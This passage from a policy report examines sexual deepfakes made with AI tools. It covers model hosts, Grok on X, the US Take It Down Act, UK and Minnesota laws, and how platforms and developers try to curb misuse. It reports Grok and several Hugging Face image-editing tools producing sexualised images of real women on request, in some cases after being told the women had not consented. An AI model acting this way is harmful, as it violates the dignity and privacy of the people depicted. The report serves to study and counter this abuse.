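Cui and colleagues also followed the links that users shared and found 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexually explicit. Of these, 864 were adapters, each for a particular person. A single archive offered 98.7% of the explicit models and nearly always listed Hugging Face or Civitai as the original source. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the models at least once, but people could still download them.

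The 63% figure shows that a determined user had a working alternative, but it doesn't measure how often deletions fail. An archive built to preserve deleted models will contain many of them, and Cui and colleagues could not count the deleted models that nobody had saved. They conclude that hosts should put more effort into stopping such models before publication than into deleting them later.

Stopping these models would probably protect celebrities most. Of the shared adapters whose names identified a celebrity, 98.6% depicted women. The Stable Diffusion version with the most celebrity adapters made 36.4% of the synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. But Cui and colleagues estimate that 55.8% of the deepfakes on the board showed people who were not celebrities. The exact share is uncertain because their classifier was right 88% of the time in a test of 100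 images.

Training an adapter to depict someone takes a supply of pictures of them, which exists for celebrities but not for most people. Newer tools can work from one photograph of a person, without an adapter. So even if a host deleted every model of a named person, a woman's colleague would be just as able to make a fake of her.

Closed tools played a smaller part on the request board, where Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of people getting sexual deepfakes out of general-purpose services with content restrictions. But in the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied in 2025, Grok received 12.9% of all mentions of models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. Some of those mentions may be complaints that Grok refused, so the share doesn't show how many images Grok made.

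### Tools that run on the host's own site

Model hosts do more than store files. Hugging Face's Spaces feature, for example, lets people use a model in their web browser without downloading anything. Because the requests pass through its service, Hugging Face is then in much the same position as the owner of a chatbot.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics tested the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June 2026. It asked each one, in a single plain request, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the top nine complied. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). The sample was small, but a request this plain should have been easy to refuse.

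AI Forensics also monitored what people asked the tools to do. It classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Women were nearly always the targets. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output, although Hugging Face prohibits NCII. In the report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) relied partly on a language model to classify the material, and did not examine private Spaces. Two days after WIRED covered the findings, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face questioning what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

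Unlike downloaded models, these tools can still be changed by their host. It could require a filter on every image-editing Space or take down those without one. This wouldn't affect people with the skill to run a model at home, but anyone who only wants to upload a photo and type a sentence would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to a nudify service that charges for the same result.

### Grok on X

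Grok combined the tool and the platform. Someone making a deepfake used to need a tool, a photo of the target, a private place to make the image, and a site to post it on. On X, a user can reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same public thread. X could therefore stop a sexual deepfake when a user requests it or before Grok posts it.

xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, and users were soon asking it to undress women in photos that the women had posted themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The period ran from 29 December to 8 January.

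The Center extrapolated its figure of 3 million from a random sample of 20,000 images, out of about 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X. It used AI software to identify the sexualised ones, which made up about 65% of the sample. Its definition included photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses and situations. The Center did not examine what users had asked for, so its total mixes edits of strangers' photos with pictures of invented people and edits that the person shown may have wanted.

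X at first held users responsible. Early in January, its safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The comparison has some force, because the user picks the target and knows whether she agreed. But X doesn't make the pictures people upload, whereas Grok, its sister company's software, made these images and could have refused the requests.

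On 9 January 2026, the company limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, and said it had no tolerance for non-consensual nudity. The subscription requirement meant that abusers had to pay and were easier to identify, but it did not make the tool less capable. A researcher whose audit Fontana and colleagues cite argued that X had only started charging for the feature and had not dealt with the risk.

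### What Grok still produced

The best evidence on the period after the restrictions comes from Fontana and colleagues. They asked X for research data under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, but X declined, so they used ten accounts to visit the page that lists Grok's replies at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March 2026.

Of the 50,041 image conversations that could be analysed, 1,526 (about 3%) ended in a sexual deepfake. One person checked every case that software had flagged, which limited how many people had to see the material. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

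Confirmed cases of abuse appeared throughout the five weeks. They usually made up a few percent of a day's image conversations, and once slightly more than 6%. Most were edits that made someone's appearance more revealing, which the January measures were supposed to stop.

Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. A filter that looks for explicit words would miss many of these, because each request can seem harmless without the photo it refers to. Fontana and colleagues argue that X needs to check the original photo, the request and the result together before Grok posts anything.

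Nine of the 839 users accounted for 20.3% of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each in the sample alone. If the 9 January rule was working, all nine were paying subscribers. X could have suspended them after a handful of requests without improving its image software. But most of the other users appeared only once, so suspending repeat offenders would have left nearly half of the cases.

The finding that private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets is less reliable than the others. The AI model's labels for the targets matched those of human annotators only 52% of the time, and the annotators often disagreed about whether someone was a private person or a content creator. Fontana and colleagues think the true share may be higher, because some private people probably ended up in other groups.

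### Why 3 million and 3% can't be compared

The figures don't show that X's restrictions cut the abuse from 65% of Grok's images to 3%, because the two percentages measure different things.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 19 February to 27 March (37 days) |
| Unit | Images | Conversations that produced an image |
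| What counts | Any photorealistic image of a person in revealing clothing or a sexual situation | A user asked Grok to sexualise a real person, and Grok did |
| Basis | Sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | 50,041 conversations |
| Result | About 65%, scaled up to about 3 million | 3.05%, with no estimate of the total |

Suppose Grok produces 100 images in 100 conversations. Forty show invented women in bikinis. Twenty are holiday photos of women already in swimwear, with only the background changed by the user. Five are edits that undress a real woman, and the other 35 contain nothing sexual. Under the same restrictions, the Center's method would count 65 sexualised images and Fontana and colleagues' method would count five.

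The 3% doesn't measure how often Grok's safeguards failed either. Fontana and colleagues selected only conversations in which Grok had produced an image, so their sample leaves out requests it refused outright. The published figures are compatible with widely different success rates. If users had made 15,000 requests that the safeguards were meant to stop and Grok had refused all but 1,526, the safeguards would have stopped about 90%. If users had made 2,000, the safeguards would have stopped about 24%.

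Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before January, so they can't tell whether the abuse fell. It probably did, because the paywall excluded most users and the measures of 14 January targeted the most common requests. But the study shows that Grok was still making sexual deepfakes in public more than a month after X announced that it had acted. The study did not cover private conversations with Grok.

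Later reports had similar findings. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform. Reuters reported that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people even when users told it that those people had not consented. The usual excuse for automated systems, that software can't know whether someone agreed, does not apply in those cases.

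### The investigations

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to make and share illegal sexual images, including deepfakes of children. On 14 October it announced that the case had reached the stage where it decides whether X met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok.

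Ofcom has also narrowed the case. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and X then changed its systems. Ofcom will keep watching the age checks, but the rest of the investigation concerns how X handles illegal content, reports and complaints. The decision may therefore depend more on X's duties as a platform that carries images than on how xAI designed the tool that makes them.

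The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok in early 2026, citing manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. This approach fits Grok better than a rule about single posts, because the Commission can examine whether X considered the danger before it added an image editor to a public network. The act sets no deadline for a decision.

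xAI has meanwhile contested some of the new rules, and has sued over Minnesota's law in this area.

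## What changed when removal became a legal duty?

In the 2024 audit of X, federal law backed copyright notices, but only X's own rules backed reports of non-consensual nudity. The Take It Down Act has since given reports of non-consensual nudity legal force in the United States. Its criminal provisions took effect in May 2025 and its removal requirements on 19 May 2026. Half a year later, almost every large platform has a reporting form and prosecutors have won a first conviction, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether reported images come down faster.

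### What the Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an adult without her consent, if the publisher means to harm her or does harm her. The crime excludes images on a matter of public concern and images of something she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 18 months for threatening to publish a deepfake. The Act does not criminalize making a deepfake without showing it to anyone. Under its own rules, a platform can only delete the post and close the account, and the person behind the account can open another.

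The Act covers fewer images than some company policies do. A deepfake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine picture, whereas X's policy also covers failed attempts. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal law about nudity and sexual acts, so an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini would normally fall outside it. In the Grok sample, the most common kind of edit made someone's appearance more revealing.

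The removal duty binds any website or app that serves the public and primarily provides a forum for user posts, as well as any site that publishes NCII as a regular part of its business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, and so are most sites that choose their own content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC interprets coverage broadly, listing social media, messaging, image-sharing, video-sharing and gaming services. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Congress never defined "primarily", so hosting services and collaboration tools can't be sure whether they are covered. Because the duty applies to images, a model host would have to remove a reported fake from its pages, but not the adapter used to make it.

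To make a valid request, the person shown or someone she has authorised must sign it, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state briefly that she believes in good faith that she did not consent, and give contact details. The Act does not list official ID, which X's form demanded in 2024. It also lets a friend with the woman's authority make the request, a departure from Meta's practice of generally ignoring reports from other people. The FTC advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to number each request so that the victim can ask what happened to it. None of the seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues compared offered a way to check on a request.

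The Act's removal section has no exception for commercial material, so a performer who has withdrawn her consent to a scene she once sold might have a right to removal that Meta's, Reddit's and Google's policies do not give her. That is uncertain because, according to ZwillGen, the Act does not explain how to resolve disputes over withdrawn consent.

Once a platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. Company policies seldom set a deadline. Still, two days is a long time for an image that is spreading, and X took about 20 hours on average to remove the images reported for copyright infringement in the audit.

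Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Removing only the reported copy, as X did in 2024, would now be hard to defend. But Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unsettled, and a cropped copy may not count as identical. The Act also doesn't require platforms to prevent the image from being uploaded again later. The FTC only asks companies to consider hashing removed images and sharing the hashes with StopNCII, while in the UK Ofcom expects hash matching from the services its measure covers.

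Breaking its own policy cost X nothing, but a platform that fails to comply with the Act can owe up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored report counted as one violation, X could have owed up to about $1.3 million for the 25 nudity reports it ignored in the audit. X received 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. If all of them had been valid requests under the Act and X had ignored one in ten, it could have owed up to about $406 million.

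These penalties are the maximum a court could impose, and only the FTC can ask for them. Copyright law differs mainly in that it lets the owner of a photo sue a platform that ignored her notice. Under the Take It Down Act, a victim whose request goes unanswered can only complain to the FTC, which has many other duties.

Under the Act, a platform is also not liable for taking down an image in good faith where the circumstances made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful. No matching protection exists for a platform that reviews an image carefully and wrongly leaves it up.

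Courts have yet to settle two questions about the removal duty. The first is whether it covers deepfakes. The Act's criminal part names real images and "digital forgeries" separately, but its removal part mentions only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a judge could infer from this that platforms need not remove deepfakes, but also gives reasons to read the Act the other way. The reading that includes deepfakes seems stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate image. The FTC reads it that way too. The second question is whether platforms keep their immunity under Section 230. Congress did not state how the two laws fit together, so a platform facing an FTC case could argue that it is still immune.

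### The first six months

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 companies of the Act. They included Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. On 19 May, the FTC opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignored a valid removal request or offered no way to make one (FTC, 2026).

Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline it had found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. It found no form that people without an account could use on five of the 16, including Apple's store, though two of those companies promised one from 19 May. Snapchat still had no option that mentioned deepfakes, while X had added a menu item that names the Act. TikTok's web form went further than the law by offering to remove explicit deepfakes even if the person shown had consented.

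The check covers only whether the forms exist. Some of them predate the deadline, and Meta told Indicator that it had complied for months. But the menus that confused victims in Li and colleagues' interviews had stayed in place through years of criticism, so it is reasonable to credit the law for at least some of the late additions. The forms can still be hard to find through Google because paid services advertise above them, according to a student review that Indicator cites.

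On 20 May, the FTC sent its first warnings to much smaller companies, 12 nudify services that appeared to offer no way to request removal. In its published template, the FTC (2026) asks each company to get in touch within 48 hours with a plan to comply, and notes that the letter is not a formal finding. The Act does not ban nudify services, so the FTC's complaint was about a missing request form, and a service could presumably resolve it by adding one. A service that shows each fake only to the customer who ordered it might also argue that it publishes nothing.

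Since then, there has been little public enforcement of the removal duty. In September, the FTC reminded victims in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) that they could complain. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act or to have published the number of complaints it has received.

Prosecutors have moved faster on the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By June 2026, the Justice Department had announced a first conviction and a further case, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*. Orrick also reported two arrests in New York. The same month, federal agents seized two domains that published fakes of famous women, including heads of state, athletes and journalists. It was the first such seizure under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing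 Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had told the Americans about the site, and the Americans shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. TechSpot noted that one office counted thousands of fakes and another counted hundreds of thousands.

A US judge could authorise the seizure even though the suspect was in France, because the site had a .com address, which an American company administers. An operator could move to an address registered elsewhere, but the arrest makes that less likely in this case. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, NCOSE, a US group that campaigns against pornography and supports the Act, treats the seizures as proof that the government is enforcing it. They are fair evidence for the criminal part of the Act, but not for the separate duty to remove reported images, which affects many more victims.

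It would be hard to test that duty by repeating the 2024 audit of X, because a valid removal request needs an identifiable person's signature and a statement that she did not consent. The audit used images of fictional women, who can't sign a request, and a volunteer who let researchers post her picture would have consented. Researchers would have to follow real cases, perhaps through a helpline that files requests for victims and records how long each removal takes.

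Even a clear fall in removal times would not show whether fewer sexual deepfakes exist. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's counts of posting end before the removal duty began. Any change in later counts would be hard to attribute to the duty, because xAI's restrictions on Grok and Ofcom's measure came in the same year.

### Britain's deadline and the crime of making a fake

The UK government announced its own 48-hour rule in February 2026. Under the plan, a platform that failed to remove a reported intimate image in time would risk a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the regulator could have it blocked in the UK. Ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill, now an act, to bring in both the rule and a ban on tools designed to make fake nudes. A fine tied to revenue should worry a large company more than a fixed sum per violation, unless the violations run into the thousands.

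British criminal law also applies at an earlier stage than the American Act. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been an offence since January 2024, and creating one or asking someone else to has been an offence since February 2026. South Korea punishes making sexual deepfakes and, since 2024, possessing or watching them. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then publishing it, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

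A creation offence covers a man who orders a fake of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. It is hard to enforce because the victim may never learn of the image and the police have no post to trace. Its effect probably depends on how many people it deters, which nobody appears to have measured.

### Laws aimed at the tools

The oldest American attempt to act against nudify services began in August 2024, when San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudify websites under existing state and federal laws, including California's law against unfair business practices. By mid-2025, according to the city attorney's office, ten sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. That is a good result for a city office suing operators who hide their identities, many of them abroad. But it did not shrink the market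 much, since the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found 181 nudify sites in March 2026.

A Minnesota law, in force from 1 August 2026, directly bans website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an intimate body part absent from the original photo of an identifiable person. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, more than nine times the federal maximum for an ignored removal request, and victims can sue. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that only one legislator did not support the law.

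xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page on a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, records what followed. Judge Donovan Frank refused to stop the law before it took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after its signing to ask. On 4 September he refused again. He found that xAI would suffer no irreparable harm from obeying the law while the case continued, but he did not consider whether the law was constitutional. In the ruling, which Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, quotes, he called the ban "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology.

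On 2 October a federal appeals court put Minnesota's ban on hold while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The state had been able to enforce the ban for only two months. MPR News (2026), in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law*, reports that xAI told the court its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. The company has also begun suing users who it alleges get round those protections.

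xAI's legal argument has support from people who dislike the company. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls nudify apps bad and the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. American courts normally strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content, unless it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The older law passed that test because it punished only people who intentionally shared an image without consent and who knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, for purposes such as medicine, education and matters of public interest. Masnick argues that the new ban is much less careful.

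Narrowing the ban to images made without consent might save it in court, but would make it harder to apply, because a photo does not show consent and users would tick a box claiming consent whether or not they had it. A flat ban avoids this problem but also bars adults from making nude images of themselves. It is now up to the appeals court to decide whether American law allows that.

### The objections to the removal duty

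Critics mainly fear that platforms will take down lawful material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. If a moderator thinks there is a 30% chance that the law covers a reported image, leaving it up carries an expected penalty of up to $15,900, while removing it carries none. Even if the FTC pursued only one such case in a thousand, the expected penalty would be about $16, which may still exceed the cost of a few minutes of a moderator's time. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless an image is clearly lawful.

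Pfefferkorn worries most about harm to trans people, sex workers whose content is consensual, and political speech. The law's text gives some basis for the worry about political speech, because the exception for matters of public concern appears in the criminal part but not in the removal part. Before he signed the bill, President Trump told Congress that he was "going to use that bill for myself too".

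ZwillGen partly answers the concern that platforms will delete everything on request. The immunity covers removals only where unlawful publication was apparent, so a platform that does this may not be fully protected. But the poster would first need to find a legal claim against the platform, and platforms' terms usually let them delete what they like. A stronger answer is that requests can only target intimate images. They are therefore of little use for suppressing an article or an argument, though they can be used effectively against a performer who earns a living from such images.

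The Act also does little about false removal requests. Techdirt complains that it sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith and gives the poster no right to appeal or to have the image restored. Copyright law has both a penalty and a way to contest a removal. The penalty may matter less than it seems, since X still accepted the audit's fictional copyright claims. Harsh penalties could also deter victims who are unsure what they can prove. A right of appeal would help wronged posters more, and Congress could add one without slowing the initial removal. Branum (2025), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that abusive requests also threaten the Act's credibility as a remedy for victims, and asks platforms to protect lawful content voluntarily.

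Enforcement may be uneven. Pfefferkorn expects companies close to the administration, especially X, to face few consequences, while those out of favour rush to appear compliant. The Justice Department backed xAI, X's sister company, against Minnesota, but that case concerned another law. The FTC seems not to have sued any other large platform, so its inaction on X isn't yet evidence of favouritism. It would be if the FTC sued X's competitors over similar failures but not X.

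The removal duty is hard to enforce against sites abroad, because a fine means little to an operator with no money in the United States. Website A in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study already appeared to ignore removal requests. The June seizures show that American prosecutors can sometimes reach such a site with foreign help, but closing that one website took a criminal investigation in three countries, and no agency could repeat that for every forum. The duty is also hard to enforce in private groups within the United States, since a victim can't identify an image she can't see.

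Figures would make all of these disputes easier to settle, but the Act does not require platforms to publish any. Techdirt has asked platforms to add Take It Down requests to the reports many already publish on copyright and other removals. The data should exist, because the FTC advises companies to number each request and WilmerHale advises them to record when each image came down. A useful report would list how many requests a platform received, how many it rejected and why, the median time to removal, and how often it restored an image after a complaint. The FTC could start by publishing the number of complaints it has received about each platform.

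## What does the record imply for relying on private policy against AI misuse?

Researchers who have studied these bans draw different lessons. Some value any rule that makes abuse harder, even if determined users get around it. Some think companies act only when inaction hurts them. Others think acting against one site achieves little because an image depends on a chain of services, or that the AI models have to refuse. These views overlap, and one team holds two of them, but they imply different priorities.

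### Making abuse harder

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that a company achieves nothing by restricting its own tool because tools for making sexual deepfakes are already public. They argue that many people give up when something takes more effort, and they draw their main evidence from digital piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although a determined pirate could still find the files.

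The comparison with piracy is limited because a small obstacle may lead someone to buy a film instead of pirating it, but a man who wants a sexual fake of a colleague has no lawful alternative. He can give up or keep looking, and the piracy figures don't show which is more common.

Google's treatment of deepfake sites is more direct evidence. In 2023, Google Search sent more visitors to these sites than any other source, according to a Bloomberg finding cited in The Star's *Google works to reduce non-consensual deepfake porn in search* (2024). Google then lowered their rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) reports that in the first ten days of May 2024, visits from US desktop searches were 21% below the previous six-month average for MrDeepFakes and 25% below it for the second-largest site.

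MrDeepFakes still got 60% of its traffic from search that June, according to Indicator's *Faked Up 12*. If the 21% fall applied to all its search visits and other visits held steady, the site lost about 14% of its total traffic. Ten days is a short period, and the figures include no comparison site, but the timing is consistent with the change causing the fall. People who already knew the address could still go straight to the site, so the missing visitors were probably the more casual ones.

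Ten leading nudify sites, which make the fakes, received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women, cited research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar that found Google had not kept a 2024 pledge to remove or bury links to nudify services.

Barriers also affect some makers much more than others. People who run models at home lose little when an app store removes an app. In the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, about 90% of reactions to shared adapters were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to commercial nudify services were negative. Barriers affect schoolchildren far more. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected around the world, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that many of the makers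 are minors with little technical skill. A pupil who has to install and run an open model is much more likely to give up than one who only has to tap on an advert. The case for imperfect bans is therefore strongest for app stores, adverts and search results, where outsiders have repeatedly found enforcement weak.

### Making inaction expensive

Li, who led the 2024 audit of X, concluded that legal pressure works but relying on platforms' goodwill does not. US federal law punishes people who post sexual deepfakes and requires platforms to remove them. Medeiros and colleagues want to extend legal responsibility to people who request fakes, teach others to make them or supply the tools.

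The audit supports a narrow version of this view. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright infringement and left up a comparable set reported under its own rule, so it could respond when it had a reason to. But copyright law mainly makes companies answer complaints and does not require them to look for infringing files, and pirated material is still easy to find. A similar law for sexual deepfakes would still miss those that nobody reports.

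Companies also respond to pressures other than legal liability. Civitai removed its models of real people to keep its chance of taking card payments, and Reddit closed r/deepfakes under press coverage. These pressures differ in how long they last. Apple and Google removed apps that testers had named, and testers then found others. A legal duty or a payment company's condition also applies to material that no journalist has found.

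Even obvious promotion continued where a company faced no such cost. Graphika followed a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very probably automated, that promoted one nudify service more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026. The posts used 16 near-identical formats, so ordinary spam software could have caught them. The posts Graphika examined closely had almost no engagement, which limits the harm they did but also suggests that X earned little from them and had no strong reason to remove them.

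The Take It Down Act did not provide that reason, because it covers images and not the tools that make them. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudify services using Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram or X to reach customers in the two weeks after the Act passed. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* later counted at least 4,431 nudifier adverts on Meta since 4 December 2025. Some appeared to lead to scams that never delivered the promised nudes, and Meta's ordinary fraud rules should have caught those.

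Liability deters individuals only if they know about it. In August 2025, one 4chan user assured British members that AI pornography of celebrities was still technically legal, although sharing it without consent had been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. Medeiros and colleagues also warn that wider liability could do unintended harm, as online age checks have. A law against teaching people to make sexual deepfakes would need to exempt a general tutorial on image software that thousands of artists use.

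### The chain behind an image

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian think that removing one image, app or site at a time never ends, because another soon appears. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, they sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories. Training data, models and apps create the images, and websites distribute them. Forums, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the images and tools. Code and model hosts support the whole system, as do companies that provide web hosting, domain names or sign-in. Payment companies let sellers earn money.

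Grok, which both made images and published them on X, shows why the map is useful. When X limited the Grok account to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through its website and apps. Graphika found that Grok also named and linked to nudify services when users asked which app had made a picture. Other companies in the chain can also apply pressure. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store over sexualised deepfakes.

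Lawmakers have mostly not regulated the technology companies involved. Ding and her colleagues read 63 laws on intimate deepfakes from 44 US states and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies. Most of the others punish individuals. Minnesota's ban on nudify tools came too late to be included in that count.

The table sets out what followed when someone acted on one link.

| Link | Action | What followed |
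|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Google demoted deepfake sites in 2024 | Search visits to the two largest fell by 21% and 25% |
| Payment companies | Civitai's card processor cut it off in May 2025 | Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users copied more than 5,000 to another host |
| Service providers | An unnamed provider dropped MrDeepFakes in May 2025 | The site closed, while posting on three others rose above forecast |
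| App stores | Apple and Google removed apps that testers had identified | Testers kept finding more |
| Advertising | Meta sued one advertiser and removed adverts | Thousands of further adverts ran |
| Referral rewards | One nudify service changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel rewards | Mentions of it on six Reddit forums fell sharply |

The last row comes from Medeiros and colleagues. The service had been the most mentioned on those forums, and later posts about it were mostly complaints about lost credits. Some of its promoters moved to other services. Reddit's own rules played no visible part, since none of the ten most active promoters had been banned from the forums where they posted.

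Payment companies and service providers have had the largest immediate effect, because they can stop a whole business. There are also few of them. Two companies served most of the nudify sites that Indicator examined, while the sites can reopen under new names. But businesses adapt when they lose these services. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review research finding that cutting off income has a limited deterrent effect, and they note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its card processor left. Search demotion reduced visits but did not close any sites. Removing apps and adverts one at a time has the weakest record.

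None of these actions has been shown to reduce the total number of sexual deepfakes. Ding and her colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how a change at one link affects the others, and they propose starting with Civitai's ban. Their theory is hard to test without such studies. Every failure of a single action looks like support for coordinated action, but no group of search engines, payment companies and hosts has tried it.

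### Safeguards inside the models

Kamachee and colleagues put most responsibility on developers, and their best evidence is a comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first, released in 2022, on loosely filtered web data that included pornography. It removed adult content from the training data for version 2, released that November. The training data for the next major version, released in July 2023, seems to have included sexual material again.

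The team's search of Civitai for sexual images made with each generation returned at least 179,345 results for the first, 128 for version 2 and at least 300,000 for the third. Users had also built adapted models that they tagged as sexual, with 37,075 for the first generation, 186 for version 2 and 19,015 for the third.

Filtering doesn't explain all of that gap, because people barely used version 2 for anything. The published ratios of sexual to non-sexual models imply about 930 non-sexual models for version 2, compared with about 76,000 for the first generation. If users had built sexual models from version 2 at the first generation's rate, there would have been about 456 instead of 186. The filter may therefore have cut the sexual share by more than half, with the model's general unpopularity explaining the rest of the gap. The filter's effect is hard to separate from that unpopularity,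 since users complained that version 2 was bad at sexual content and at depicting celebrities.

Openly downloadable models weaken this case in another way. Users who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 could keep using the first generation, which Stability AI could not withdraw. Cui and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion models were still the main source of fully synthetic images on 4chan's request board in early 2026. One careful developer therefore can't reduce the supply much while people can make the same images with an earlier, less careful release. It can avoid making things worse, which matters most when a new model is much better than anything already public.

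Video generators are at that point now, and their developers disclose little. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open video models. The report on the leading model for sexual video had one sentence on filtering its training data. Another developer said by email that it had filtered out some sexual material. No developer reported testing whether users could retrain its model to make sexual content. Five licences banned non-consensual imagery, but developers can't enforce a licence when the model runs on someone's home computer.

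Developers could do more before release by training a finished model further to suppress what it learned about sexual images, a method called unlearning. Most versions are fragile, but Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual content while leaving the model able to learn harmless images. That would stop some hobbyists, though probably not someone willing to train for longer.

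A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can do much more to prevent misuse, if it chooses to. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 this way in 2022, it filtered the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and checked the finished images. Researchers still got the model to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people. Grok also ran on its owner's servers, but one researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images that it produced in one hour on 8 January 2026.

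Nudify services are a harder problem, because their makers want the result that safeguards are meant to prevent. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that the usual advice, such as blocking certain words in requests, doesn't fit these tools, because the customer uploads a photo and types nothing. An Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Such a law could reach a large company with offices and income in the United States, but it poses much less risk to an anonymous seller abroad.

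### How child sexual abuse material differs

Companies already work under a stricter system for sexual images of children. Any sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal under US law, so companies don't have to determine consent. Police and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known images. A US company that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to police. US law does not require companies to search for the material, but many large ones do. Their private rules work better here because the law clearly defines what is banned and outside organisations supply verified lists.

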